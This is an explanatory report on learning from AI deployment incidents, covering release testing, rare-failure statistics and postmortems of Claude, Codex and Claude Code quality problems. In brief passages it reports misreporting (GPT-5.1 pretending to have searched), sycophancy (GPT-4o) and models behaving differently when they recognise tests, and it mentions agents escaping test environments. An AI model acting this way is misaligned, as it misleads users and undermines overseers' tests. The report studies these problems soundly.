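# Learning from deployment incidents in AI systems: rollbacks, production failures and feedback from live use

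## What a deployment incident is and how models are released

A deployment incident is a failure of an artificial intelligence (AI) system that caused harm, or could have, while the system was in real use by the public or within the developer's own organisation. Most of these systems run on large language models, which are programs that learned from huge quantities of text to produce answers or computer code. When connected to tools, they can also take actions such as sending an email or changing a file. Developers test these programs before release but still find failures afterwards that the tests missed. They use those failures to fix the current system and to build tests for the next one.

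The running example is an invented online shoe shop that refunds full-price shoes within 30 days but offers only exchanges on sale shoes. Its chatbot runs on a model rented from an AI company. One week, the chatbot starts telling customers that they can return any pair for a refund. A woman buys sale boots because of that answer, and the shop then refuses to refund her.

### Incidents, errors, outages and misuse

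The AI Incident Database is a public archive of reported harms, and its editors have made thousands of decisions about what to include. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, define an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. To decide whether a system is implicated, they ask whether that particular harm would probably have happened in much the same way without it. The system need not be the only cause. The boots case passes this test because, without the chatbot, the customer would have read the policy page or asked a clerk. If a visitor had asked the same question and bought nothing, Atherton and McGregor would usually treat the wrong answer as a product error, because nobody relied on it.

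An event is a near harm only if something outside the system prevents the harm. Atherton and McGregor count a near harm when a robot moves dangerously and a worker cuts the power, but usually not when the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down, because its safeguard worked. In the shop, it would be a near harm if a clerk spotted the wrong answer in the chat log and phoned the customer before she paid.

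*Name it to tame it*, which presents the definitions of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), uses "AI incident" more narrowly, for events that lead to actual harm, and "AI hazard" for those that could plausibly do so. Under these definitions, the clerk's phone call makes the event a hazard rather than an incident. That distinction is sensible for a regulator who counts injuries, but it matters much less to an engineer, who has to repair the same fault either way, so this report uses "deployment incident" for both. The broader term is somewhat vague, since people can disagree about what "could have" caused harm. Counts made under different definitions also aren't comparable.

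In a quality incident, the service keeps answering but the answers get worse, whereas in an outage it stops answering and everyone can see that it has. *Model output quality* (2025), an entry on Anthropic's public status page, records a quality incident in which some replies from the company's Claude models degraded.

In deliberate misuse, the system works as its user wants, as when someone clones a voice to defraud a pensioner. The AI Incident Database includes such cases, but developers can learn little about failures from them, and the remedies lie more in deciding who gets access and in policing. Some cases are mixed. An attacker may exploit a mistake that the model makes without his prompting, and that mistake is a failure for the developer to repair.

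### Use inside the company counts

Real use often begins well before the public launch. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) distinguishes this from development because an internally deployed system already does work for the company, while a tool in development does not yet operate. Anthropic's staff, for example, had the model Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before the company announced it, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues).

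Internal versions often carry fewer safeguards and wider permissions. Kwon and Casper mention "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, and systems that can change experimental code or start training runs. A failure in such a system can do more damage than a chatbot's wrong answer, and fewer outsiders can see it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an example. Employees had limited, monitored access to a model built for very long tasks, which no customer had used yet. The model behaved in unwanted ways that the existing tests had not captured. The company paused access, built new tests from the failures, strengthened the model and its safeguards, and then restored limited access.

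The law is less settled on what "deploy" means. Stix and colleagues read more than 20 enacted and proposed legal texts from the United States and the European Union and found that in most of them the word could cover more than public or commercial release. Laws in California and New York explicitly address internal use, but Kwon and Casper point out that these laws do not define key terms such as "extensively".

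### The layers of a deployed system

The model is only one part of what a company deploys. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the science, gives the example of GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other software.

The model weights are the bottom layer. They are the numbers that training adjusts, and they determine how the model responds to a given text. Changing them can alter behaviour in every conversation, as in the GPT-4o update of April 2025 that made ChatGPT flatter its users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) discusses that update.

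The serving software runs those weights on chips. It sends each request to a server and picks each next token (a word or piece of a word) from the probabilities that the model computes. This software can fail even when the weights haven't changed. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes a misconfiguration on some servers in August 2025 that occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that rarely fit the context. Some users who wrote in English got replies with Thai or Chinese characters in the middle.

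The parts above the serving software turn a general model into a product. The system prompt contains standing instructions that the developer places before the user's messages. The shoe shop's system prompt gives the shop's name, the tone to take and the refund policy. The harness is the software around the model that manages its context (the text it has to work from), its tools and its settings. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls much the same thing "scaffolding". The shop's harness looks up a customer's order and pastes it into the conversation. Filters are separate checks that block harmful inputs or outputs. A filter set too strictly could stop the chatbot from discussing refunds at all, even when the model would have answered correctly.

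A run of complaints in spring 2026 about Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, shows how independent these layers are. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes, none of them in the weights:

- On March 4 the company lowered the default setting for how long the model reasons, from high to medium, to cut delays.
- On March 26 it changed the harness to clear the model's old reasoning once, after a session had stood idle for an hour. A bug cleared it again on every later turn, and the agent seemed forgetful.
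- On April 16 it added a line to the system prompt that limited the text between tool calls to 25 words and most final replies to 100. A broader set of tests later included one on which the line cost 3%.

The API, the interface other companies' software uses to call the same models, was unaffected. Anthropic fixed the bug and rolled back the other two changes. A rollback replaces a released model, prompt or piece of software with an earlier version. Users had complained of a regression, which is a behaviour that worked in an earlier version and fails in a later one.

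When people say that "the model got worse", the cause may be in any of these layers, and different companies may control them. The shoe shop writes its own system prompt, while its supplier controls the weights and the serving software, so either company can break the chatbot without the other changing anything.

### An ordinary release

OpenAI's description of how it updated the models in ChatGPT as of spring 2025 is a fair guide to general practice. Engineers start from a base model, which has learned to predict text, and give it further training, known as post-training. The model first learns from examples of ideal responses. It then goes through reinforcement learning, in which it writes responses to a prompt, a reward signal scores them, and the training makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Engineers use several reward signals at once to measure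 whether a response is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The relative weights of these signals shape the resulting model. Engineers often test many small adjustments separately before combining them into one candidate model.

The candidate then goes through offline evaluation, tests on a fixed set of prompts or tasks without live users. OpenAI's tests covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and the company treated the scores as a proxy for usefulness. Expert testers also just talked to the model, which OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". Safety evaluations could block a launch, but at that time they dealt mostly with the harm a malicious user might do. The company used its results on deception and hallucination (confident false statements) more to track progress than to stop a release. For its most capable models, it added red teaming, in which people inside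 and outside the company try to make the model misbehave.

Real users get the new version only after this, and at first only a few of them do. In an A/B test, some users get the new version and others the old one, and the developer compares the two groups. OpenAI looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between paired answers, and patterns of use. A canary release sends a small share of traffic to the new version first, so that faults show before everyone is affected. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter from its handbook on running large services, calls this "effectively an A/B testing process", but developers usually run an A/B test to find out which version does better with users, and a canary to find out whether the new one is broken.

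In Google's worked example, a faulty version fails 20% of the requests it receives. If a canary release sends it only 5% of traffic, it fails 1% of all requests (0.20 × 0.05 = 0.01), compared with 20% in a full release. An error rate that small barely shows on a graph of the whole service, so engineers have to plot the two versions separately to see the fault clearly.

Mistakes are harder to detect in a chatbot canary, because Google's example relies on error codes and a misquoted refund policy doesn't produce one. The web server records the request as successful, so a person or another program has to read the answer to find the mistake. A canary may also produce few mistakes to find. Suppose the shop handles 2,000 conversations a day, one in 20 of them about refunds, and a new version gets one refund answer in five wrong. After full release, it would give 20 wrong answers a day. A 5% canary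 would handle 100 conversations a day, five of them about refunds, and give one wrong answer. The canary spares 19 customers a day but leaves the shop with only one wrong answer a day from which to detect the problem.

If the early figures look good, the developer extends the new version to everyone and moves to monitoring. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this stage as gathering user feedback, tracking performance and making repeated improvements, so a system keeps changing after launch, and each change carries risk. In Google's experience, most incidents start with a push of new software or configuration.

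### From failure to repair

Learning from a failure takes six steps: noticing it, tracing its cause, containing the damage, repairing the fault, testing the next version, and telling others. Suppose the shop's trouble began on a Monday, when an employee added a line to the system prompt telling the chatbot to answer in under 30 words. Short answers tend to leave out exceptions, and the chatbot's answers left out the one for sale shoes.

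The shop notices on Thursday, when a returns clerk deals with the third customer that week who quotes the chatbot. To trace the cause, an engineer pulls the chat logs and asks the chatbot 50 refund questions twice, with and without the new line. It gets 11 answers wrong with the line and none wrong without it. Engineers call this kind of comparison an ablation, and Anthropic used one to find the harmful line in Claude Code's prompt. To contain the damage, the engineer restores the previous week's prompt, which takes a minute. The rollback doesn't help customers to whom the chatbot has already made a false promise, so the shop decides to pay their refunds.

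The shop still wants shorter answers, so the engineer rewrites the instruction to exempt anything about refunds and has the harness paste in the full policy whenever a customer raises the subject. The 50 questions then become a regression test, a test built from a known failure and run on every later version. In its training material for developers, Anthropic likewise recommends that the team that owned an incident write an evaluation for it and keep that evaluation in the test suite. Teams without such tests tend to find problems only in live use, "where fixing one failure creates others", as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* puts it. When the supplier releases a new model in the autumn, the shop can run its 50 questions before switching.

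Telling others usually begins with a postmortem, a written account of an incident's timeline, its causes and the changes made afterwards. Google's *Postmortem Culture* lists events that commonly call for one, including data loss, visible degradation past a set threshold and a release that an engineer had to roll back. Google insists that the document blame nobody, because people who expect punishment stop reporting problems. The shop's postmortem would explain why one employee could change the prompt without a test, and would leave out the employee's name. Sending the supplier a copy might help other shops avoid the same line.

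In practice the steps overlap. During the Claude incident of 2025, Anthropic reported on September 12 that one of the faults had also reached another model, Opus 3. Ten minutes later it said it had identified the root causes and was moving to monitoring. According to its postmortem, Anthropic also rolled back a change on Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although its engineers could not reproduce the suspected compiler bug on that model. The company published the postmortem on September 17, six weeks after the first bug went live.

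## Why tests before release miss failures

The shoe shop's 50 refund questions are a small offline evaluation, and a chatbot that answers all of them correctly can still mislead customers. A developer's much larger test suite has the same weaknesses, and adding more prompts would fix only some of them.

### Failures too rare to appear

Suppose a model fails on a fraction p of messages, and a tester tries n independently chosen messages. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of seeing at least one is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

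A test of 10,000 prompts has about a 5% chance of catching a failure that happens once in 200,000 messages, whereas 10 million live messages produce about 50 cases. A tester would need about 600,000 prompts for a 95% chance of seeing the failure even once. OpenAI expects one in 200,000 to be roughly the rarest failure rate it can measure by replaying past conversations through an unreleased model (*Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment*, 2026).

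A test without failures does put an upper bound on the failure rate p. The 95% upper bound is the p at which n trials would all succeed 5% of the time, so (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and for small p this is very nearly p = 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule, for n above 30, to surgeons reporting operations with no complications. For the shop, 50 correct answers give an upper bound of about 6%, which could mean six wrong answers a day in 100 daily refund conversations.

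The rule assumes that the trials are independent and resemble live use. Ten rewordings of one question aren't ten independent trials if the chatbot treats them all alike. Repetition also matters, because a model picks its words partly at random and can answer the same prompt well a thousand times and badly once. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five openly available models. When Llama-3.1-8B replied once to each request, always choosing the most likely words, it answered 1.6% of them harmfully. With 10,000 randomly sampled replies per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests. The second figure depends heavily on the AI judge that graded the replies. If the judge wrongly flagged an average of one harmless reply in 10,000, it would count 63% of the requests as failures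 even if Llama never answered harmfully. The result is still a good reason to try a prompt more than once before calling it safe.

### Forecasting from a small test

When a failure is too rare to appear in testing, testers can measure how close the model comes to it. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate an "elicitation probability" for each test prompt, the chance that a single reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Most of these probabilities are tiny. They use the highest ones to predict the highest probability in a much larger set of prompts.

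It first converts each probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which spreads out the small values. Let S(ψ) be the share of prompts that score above ψ. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and the like, suggests that log S(ψ) often falls along a nearly straight line among the highest scores:

log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b.

Jones and colleagues fit the line log S = aψ + b to the ten highest scores in the test, where S is the fraction of prompts that score above ψ. The worst of n live prompts should score near the point where S = 1/n, so they extend the line to ψ = −(log n + b)/a and convert that score back into a probability.

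To check the method, the researchers had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They split these prompts into small "evaluation" sets and large "deployment" sets. In most experiments, they computed the probability of one particular harmful sentence, or of a keyword in it, instead of generating replies, which takes much more compute. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst result among 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value.

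Across all their settings the figure was 72%, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both numbers cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have been off by more than three orders of magnitude on average. Many of those errors involved very small probabilities, since the average absolute error stayed below 0.02. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. This comparison matters more for safety, because a forecast that is too low makes a system look safer than it is.

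The experiment deliberately avoided one difficulty by drawing the small and large sets from the same source. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tried the method on real user prompts marked as toxic, counting a reply as a failure if it began with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. One explanation they give is that live use contains rare kinds of prompt that a small test lacks, and a line fitted to ordinary prompts can't account for those. They address this by training the model itself until the forecast becomes accurate. In a game where the model had to keep a password secret, this training cut the forecast's squared error about 60-fold.

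Other later methods need fewer samples to estimate how often rare failures occur. Angell and colleagues alter a model's internal activity so that it fails often, then weight each reply by how likely the original model was to produce it. Their method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than simple repeated sampling, but it requires access to the model's internals. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, use only the model's replies. They keep the prompts that produce the most severe behaviour, generate variants of those, and repeat, multiplying the probabilities of the successive steps. As few as 200 queries were enough to estimate how often models produced extremely long outputs. However, their prompts are generated mathematically rather than taken from users, and they warn against reading the results as rates in live use. All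 of these methods also require someone to specify the behaviour in advance.

### Declines too small to stand out

A common fault can escape notice if it makes the system only slightly worse. Suppose a coding agent solves 70% of tasks and its new version would solve 67%. Each measured score varies by chance, because it comes from a limited sample. Testers commonly accept a 5% risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed (the 5% level) and want an 80% chance of catching a real fall (80% power). If each version gets its own independent sample, the number of tasks per version is

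n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.67 × 0.33) / 0.03² ≈ 3,760.

The first bracket contains the values of the normal distribution that match those two demands, and the second is the combined variance of the two scores. The divisor is the square of the fall, so detecting a fall half as large takes about four times as many tasks. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, has 500 tasks. With independent samples of that size, a comparison held to the same standard would reliably detect only falls of about eight points or more.

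Testing both versions on the same tasks and comparing them task by task can greatly reduce the number of tasks needed. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the variance of the difference between versions A and B as Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B). The covariance is positive when both versions tend to score lower on the same tasks, which reduces the variance of the difference. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that this paired variance was usually close to the variance of one model's score alone. That is about half the unpaired variance, so the number of tasks needed falls from 3,760 to under 1,900.

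Two versions of one product should agree more often than two unrelated models. Suppose that 7% of tasks go from pass to fail and 4% go from fail to pass, again a fall of three points. The other 89% have the same result on both versions and don't affect the difference, so about 950 tasks are enough to detect the fall. For pass-or-fail results like these, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points to McNemar's test, a method from 1947 that uses only the tasks on which the versions disagree.

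Running each task several times and averaging the results reduces the noise further. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang puts the smallest statistically significant difference at 11 points for unpaired scores, 8 for paired ones, and 2 to 4 when the tester also averages repeated answers. But averaging can't remove the noise that comes from which problems happen to be on the test.

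Developers often skip these precautions. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for such comparisons, re-analysed one public leaderboard and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring models were not statistically significant. The margin of error can also look too small when test questions are related. Miller discusses a set of 2,500 mathematics questions that consists of 250 questions in several languages, and accounting for this nearly doubled the margin of error. A developer who ignores these problems can miss a decline, or roll back a good version because of a chance dip.

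### Prompts chosen for known risks

People write tests for failures they have seen or can imagine, so the tests have no prompts designed to provoke a new kind of failure and no grader designed to recognise it. After release, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had run a search. Nobody had a test for this "calculator hacking", which OpenAI later classified as a new kind of misbehaviour. Test results for the GPT-4o update that flattered users had also looked good.

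Even for known risks, testing a new model on prompts where earlier models failed is a poor way to predict how often it will fail in use. OpenAI keeps collections of difficult prompts from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested whether results on these prompts could predict which kinds of disallowed content would become more or less common after a release. When the rate in live use changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the results correctly predicted the direction of the change 54% of the time, barely better than chance.

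Tests before release miss failures partly because of how the test examples are selected. Suppose two equally good models each fail on 1% of messages, but mostly on different ones. If a tester collects only the messages that the old model got wrong, the old model fails on all of them and the new one on about 1%, so the new model looks a hundred times better even though it is no better overall. Such a collection works well as a regression test for particular faults, but its score doesn't estimate quality in live use.

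### Inputs that differ from the test

Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a system was trained or tested on and those it receives in use. It can make a system fail more often even if the system hasn't changed. Suppose the shop's chatbot gets 20% of refund questions about sale shoes wrong and all others right. If sale shoes make up 5% of refund questions in the autumn, it answers 1% of refund questions wrongly (0.05 × 0.20). If their share rises to 60% during the January sale, the error rate rises to 12%. A test with the autumn's mix of questions would have given the correct error rate for the autumn but not for January.

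Williams and colleagues list new applications, world events, newly connected tools and seasonal habits among the things that change the mix of requests a model receives. In their data on ChatGPT, rates of misbehaviour often varied more from week to week under one model than they changed when a new model replaced it. OpenAI also changed system prompts during those weeks, so the variation can't all be attributed to users' inputs. People also give a better model harder work once they learn what it can do, which changes its inputs. Angell and colleagues found that ordinary rewrites of a request, with no intent to trick the model, could change the chance of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude.

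Systems with similarly good test scores may behave differently on unfamiliar inputs. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues trained the same image classifier 50 times, changing only the random numbers that set its starting weights. On held-out images, which were similar to the training images but not used in training, accuracy averaged 75.9% with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. The classifiers had learned different ways of recognising objects, and the ordinary test did not reveal the differences.

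D'Amour and colleagues call a training process underspecified when it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data. Those models can still fail to different degrees on new kinds of data, which distribution shift alone doesn't explain, since it should affect identically trained models in the same way. The team found this pattern in ten versions of a system that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The versions performed much alike on pictures from familiar cameras but diverged on a type of camera missing from the training data. A hospital that had approved one version on its test score could have received, after a routine retraining, a version that performed quite differently on that type of camera.

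These models were much smaller than today's chatbots, so the numbers don't transfer to them. But the reasoning applies to every update that involves new training. An equal score on the old test is weak evidence that the new model will behave like the old one in situations the test doesn't cover.

### Changes that do harm only together

Two changes that are harmless when tested separately can do damage together. Suppose one line in the shop's system prompt says "answer in under 60 words" and another says "always greet the customer by name and mention today's offers". Either line alone leaves room for the exception about sale shoes, but with both, the greeting and offers take up the space the exception needs. In the Claude Code case, Anthropic likewise found that its instruction to write less harmed coding "in combination with other prompt changes".

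Ten separate changes form 45 pairs and 1,013 combinations of two or more, far too many to test one by one. Proving that a particular pair is at fault also takes many runs. The engineer has to run four versions (with neither change, with each alone, and with both) and compare the effect of one change with and without the other. This comparison has twice the variance of a simple comparison between two versions, so it needs twice as many tasks per version. With independent samples and scores around 70%, detecting a joint effect of three percentage points would take roughly 30,000 runs in total, compared with about 7,500 for the simple comparison.

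The practical answer is to test the exact combination of prompt, harness and model that will be released, which takes no more work than testing any other version. This works for a single release, but it's harder when several teams change these parts on different days, or when a supplier updates the model that a customer's prompt runs on, because the combination in use may be one nobody chose to test.

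### Faults outside the model

An offline evaluation often calls the model directly, with a clean prompt and a fresh session. Users reach the model through servers, a harness, stored conversations and an app, and the evaluation misses faults in any of these. If the shop's engineer types the 50 questions straight into the supplier's interface, the test skips the code that pastes in the customer's order, so it could give a perfect score even while that code was pasting in another customer's order.

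Claude Code's memory bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and InfoQ (2026), a software news site, reports that Anthropic's staff were using different builds from the public's. Test environments can also give misleading results when the software has no bug. Williams and colleagues reran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own live use and compared the results with its original behaviour. Their worst errors in forecasting misbehaviour came mainly from differences between the test and live environments, such as how tools responded, and much less from differences in the conversations.

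Testers can close much of this gap by running their prompts through the public product, in long and interrupted sessions as well as fresh ones. This is slower, and it is risky when the product is an agent that can send emails or delete files. Testers then have to simulate those tools, and any inaccuracy in the simulation adds a new source of error.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. Many tests are easy to spot because they pose exam-style questions or ask for a file called "solution.py". In one OpenAI experiment, a model was asked to sort records into tests and real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of the records from conventional tests as tests, compared with about 5% of live conversations.

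A model's ability to recognize a test does no harm when the test is arithmetic, where the right answer is the same either way, but it can bias tests of conduct, such as whether an agent will cheat or deceive when it gets the chance. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of such situations in live use but in only 0.1% of those it identifies as tests. If it identified every prompt in a million-prompt test, the result would be a very precise estimate of 0.1%, a tenth of the true rate. A larger sample would reduce random error but not this bias.

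The labelling experiment measured whether a model could identify a test when asked, not whether it would think about it unprompted or act on it. Williams and colleagues therefore also read the models' written reasoning. In alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developers intend, models explicitly mentioned being in such a test far more often than in live use, and graders more often judged that these remarks had affected what the model did. The bias is a real concern, but its size is uncertain, partly because a model could recognise a test without writing so.

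### What tests before release do better

Despite these weaknesses, developers must use tests before release to find some failures before users do, such as a model giving working instructions for a nerve agent or an AI agent wiping a hospital's records. Deliberate testing is very good at finding failures that people already fear.

Red teaming can find rare failures because it tests for them directly instead of sampling typical use. Suppose one live message in a million uses a certain trick to obtain dangerous instructions, and the trick works 30% of the time. A random sample of 10,000 messages has about a 1% chance of containing one such attempt, while a red team that writes 100 of them would see about 30 failures. The result doesn't show how often the failure would occur in live use, but for a harm this serious the developer can act without knowing that. OpenAI also regards conventional tests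 as better for rare, severe risks, and presents its replay of past conversations as an addition to them.

Testers can also control what a failure can harm. They can give an agent a copy of a database with invented customers, let it delete everything, and restore the copy. But Schwarzer and Niekum point out that a test that deliberately provokes severe failures may itself be dangerous. For example, an agent that gets out of its test environment can do real damage before its release.

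## Noticing a failure in live use and tracing its cause

Requests to Anthropic's Claude models began to fail at 17:23 UTC on June 16, 2026, and the company posted six minutes later that it was investigating, according to Anthropic's *Elevated errors across many models* (2026). About one request in ten was returning an error, and monitoring software can count errors and alert an engineer within minutes. It has no errors to count in a quality incident, when requests succeed but the model's responses get worse. One such incident began on August 5, 2025, and Anthropic didn't deploy a fix until September 4.

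### What each signal misses

Automated checks can also track response times, costs and simple patterns in the text, such as a Thai character in an English reply. But they can't easily tell the shoe shop's real refund policy from a fluent but wrong version of it.

A thumbs-down rating measures the quality of an answer more directly, and it is tied to a particular reply. But people rate an answer on what they know at the time. The woman with the sale boots got the answer she hoped for, so if she had rated it at all, she would have clicked thumbs-up. She learned that the answer was wrong only when she tried to return the boots, long after the chat had ended.

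Bug reports contain more detail, because the user describes the problem and can attach the conversation. Few users file them, though, and a company that runs a model inside automated software may have nobody reading its replies. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* quotes a Reddit user warning that quality drops in such pipelines are "silent until 3 tasks downstream".

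Public complaints often come early, but the programmer Simon Willison remarks in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* that complaints of a model getting worse often turn out to be unfounded. Chance alone produces some of them. If a model fails at 10% of tasks and a million people each give it five, about ten of them will see all five fail. After one of them posts about it, others may start blaming ordinary mistakes on the same supposed decline.

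Usage figures are ambiguous too. A fault may drive people away, but it may also raise traffic for a while because people ask again after a bad answer.

### Why a small fault disappears in the total

Suppose users complain about 1% of normal replies and 10% of faulty ones. If a fault affects a share s of all replies, the overall complaint rate is

0.01 × (1 − s) + 0.10 × s = 0.01 + 0.09s.

Under the assumed complaint rates, a fault affecting 0.8% of traffic raises the overall complaint rate from 1% to 1.07%, and one affecting 16% raises it to 2.44%. The traffic shares are real figures from August 2025, when one of Anthropic's faults affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at the start and 16% in its worst hour.

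With 100,000 replies a day, the smaller fault adds 72 complaints to the usual 1,000. If chance were the only source of variation, the daily count would typically move by about 30 in either direction, and an engineer would soon notice 72 extra. But complaints also rise and fall with the day of the week, price changes and popular posts. If these move the count by 100 a day, the extra 72 don't stand out. The larger fault raises the count to 2,440, which anyone would notice, but an engineer still couldn't identify the cause from the total.

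The same 72 extra complaints are much easier to notice if an engineer can sort complaints by server. The faulty servers produced 800 replies that day and drew 80 complaints instead of the normal eight, a tenfold rise, whereas total complaints rose by only 7%. Recording the server, software version and time with each complaint can therefore help more than collecting more complaints. Neither helps with a mistake like the shop's, where faulty replies draw no more complaints than good ones.

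### Three faults at once: Claude in August and September 2025

Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs, and sells access both directly and through Amazon's and Google's cloud services. A fault can therefore appear in only one combination of model, chip and seller. Anthropic later explained that three such faults overlapped in August 2025.

The routing error came first, on August 5. Anthropic was preparing servers that could handle a million tokens of context, and 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests went to them by mistake and got worse responses. On August 29 engineers made a routine change to how requests were spread across servers, which unintentionally sent many more short requests to the long-context servers. The misrouted share peaked at 16% in one hour on August 31. Anthropic's routing is "sticky", meaning that a user's later messages tend to go to the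 same server as earlier ones, so some people got poor answers repeatedly while others noticed nothing. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. The misrouted share never passed 0.18% on Amazon's service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's.

The output corruption began on August 25 with a misconfiguration of TPU servers. It put Thai or Chinese characters into English replies and obvious syntax errors into code. It affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until August 28, and Sonnet 4 until Anthropic rolled the change back on September 2. Willison quotes an early notice from the company that describes a faulty rollout that degraded Opus 4.1 for 56.5 hours.

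The compiler fault was the hardest to find because an earlier workaround had been hiding it. The fault was in the step where the serving software picks the next token from the likely candidates. Claude is too large for a single chip, so the software has to combine candidates from several chips into one ranking. In December 2024 engineers added the workaround after finding that the software occasionally dropped the most probable token when the "temperature" was zero, a setting at which the model should always choose that token.

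In August 2025, Anthropic's engineers traced this problem to a mismatch in precision. The model computed its probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip, converted some steps to 32 bits to run faster. The highest-ranked token could differ between the two sets of numbers, and that token sometimes vanished from the list. On August 25 or 26 (Anthropic gives both dates), the engineers released new token-selection code that fixed the mismatch. They removed the workaround because they believed it was no longer needed.

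Removing the workaround exposed another bug. To find the most probable tokens quickly, the software used an approximate method that was supposed to make mistakes only among unlikely tokens. For certain batch sizes and model configurations, it returned completely wrong candidates. The bug appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before or after it, and even on whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic confirmed the bug on Haiku 3.5 and rolled the code back there on September 4. It later switched to an exact method, accepting a small loss of efficiency. Engineers who remove a workaround should test for more than the problem it was written to solve.

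Users had begun to complain in early August, but the company couldn't distinguish their reports from normal feedback and opened an investigation only late in the month. Its evaluations hadn't shown the decline, partly because their scores were noisy and partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The reports were confusing because each fault produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms. Complaints jumped on August 29, the day of the load-balancing change, but the team didn't immediately connect the two.

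Privacy rules also slowed the work. Anthropic limits how and when its engineers can open customers' conversations, especially those that users haven't submitted as feedback. This protects customers, but engineers often need the exact failing request to reproduce a bug, and a similar request may not trigger a fault as erratic as the compiler bug.

In its September 17 postmortem, Anthropic promised evaluations that better distinguish working versions from broken ones, quality evaluations that run continuously on live systems, and tools for debugging faster from user reports while protecting privacy. It had already added a check for unexpected characters to its release process.

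### Codex in October 2025: a search without a single culprit

Weeks later, OpenAI faced similar complaints about its coding agent, Codex. The complaints had grown since the release of the GPT-5-Codex model on September 15. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo with the Codex team, 2025) describes the investigation that followed. Neither the team's own use of Codex nor its headline product figures immediately showed a problem, but OpenAI assigned some of its best engineers to investigate the complaints full-time.

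They changed the feedback command so that they could trace each report to the conversation behind it and the exact hardware that had produced the reply. This detail makes a small fault visible. They moved every employee to the same setup as customers. They also removed more than 60 feature flags, switches that turn a piece of code on for some users, to reduce the number of possible causes. Soon they were sorting through more than 100 reports a day.

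The engineers also used the ambiguous usage figures. They trained statistical models to relate hourly user retention to the software version, operating system, time of day, hardware and other features of the requests. They took some older hardware out of service because it did slightly worse in direct tests and the retention data gave this some support. They found that Codex lost accuracy in long sessions where it had repeatedly summarised its own history. A bug in token selection had also made it switch languages mid-sentence in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. At the complaint rates assumed above, a fault in 0.25% of replies would raise the complaint rate from 1% to 1.02%.

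The team concluded that it had found several small problems and no large one, but at least one more problem remained. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, Fitch, an outside user, reports that a version released on October 1 contained a security measure that ran before the main program started. It changed the environment variables, settings that one program passes to another, so tools that Codex launched could behave differently from the same tools in the user's own terminal. Fitch explains that the system fell back without an obvious error message, and only in release builds on certain setups. Fitch reported the cause on January 8, 2026, more than three months after the release. The fault may not explain many of the autumn complaints, but a dedicated team had missed it during a week of full-time searching.

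### Claude Code in March and April 2026

The complaints about Claude Code in spring 2026 came from the lower reasoning effort, the memory bug and the length limit described earlier. Each got past Anthropic's checks in a different way.

At the high effort setting, Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed frozen. Anthropic's tests had found slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits on most tasks at medium, which the company considered a good tradeoff. It misjudged what customers wanted. Anthropic explained the change in a dialog box and later made the setting easier to find, but most users stayed on medium. After more complaints, it reversed the decision on April 7.

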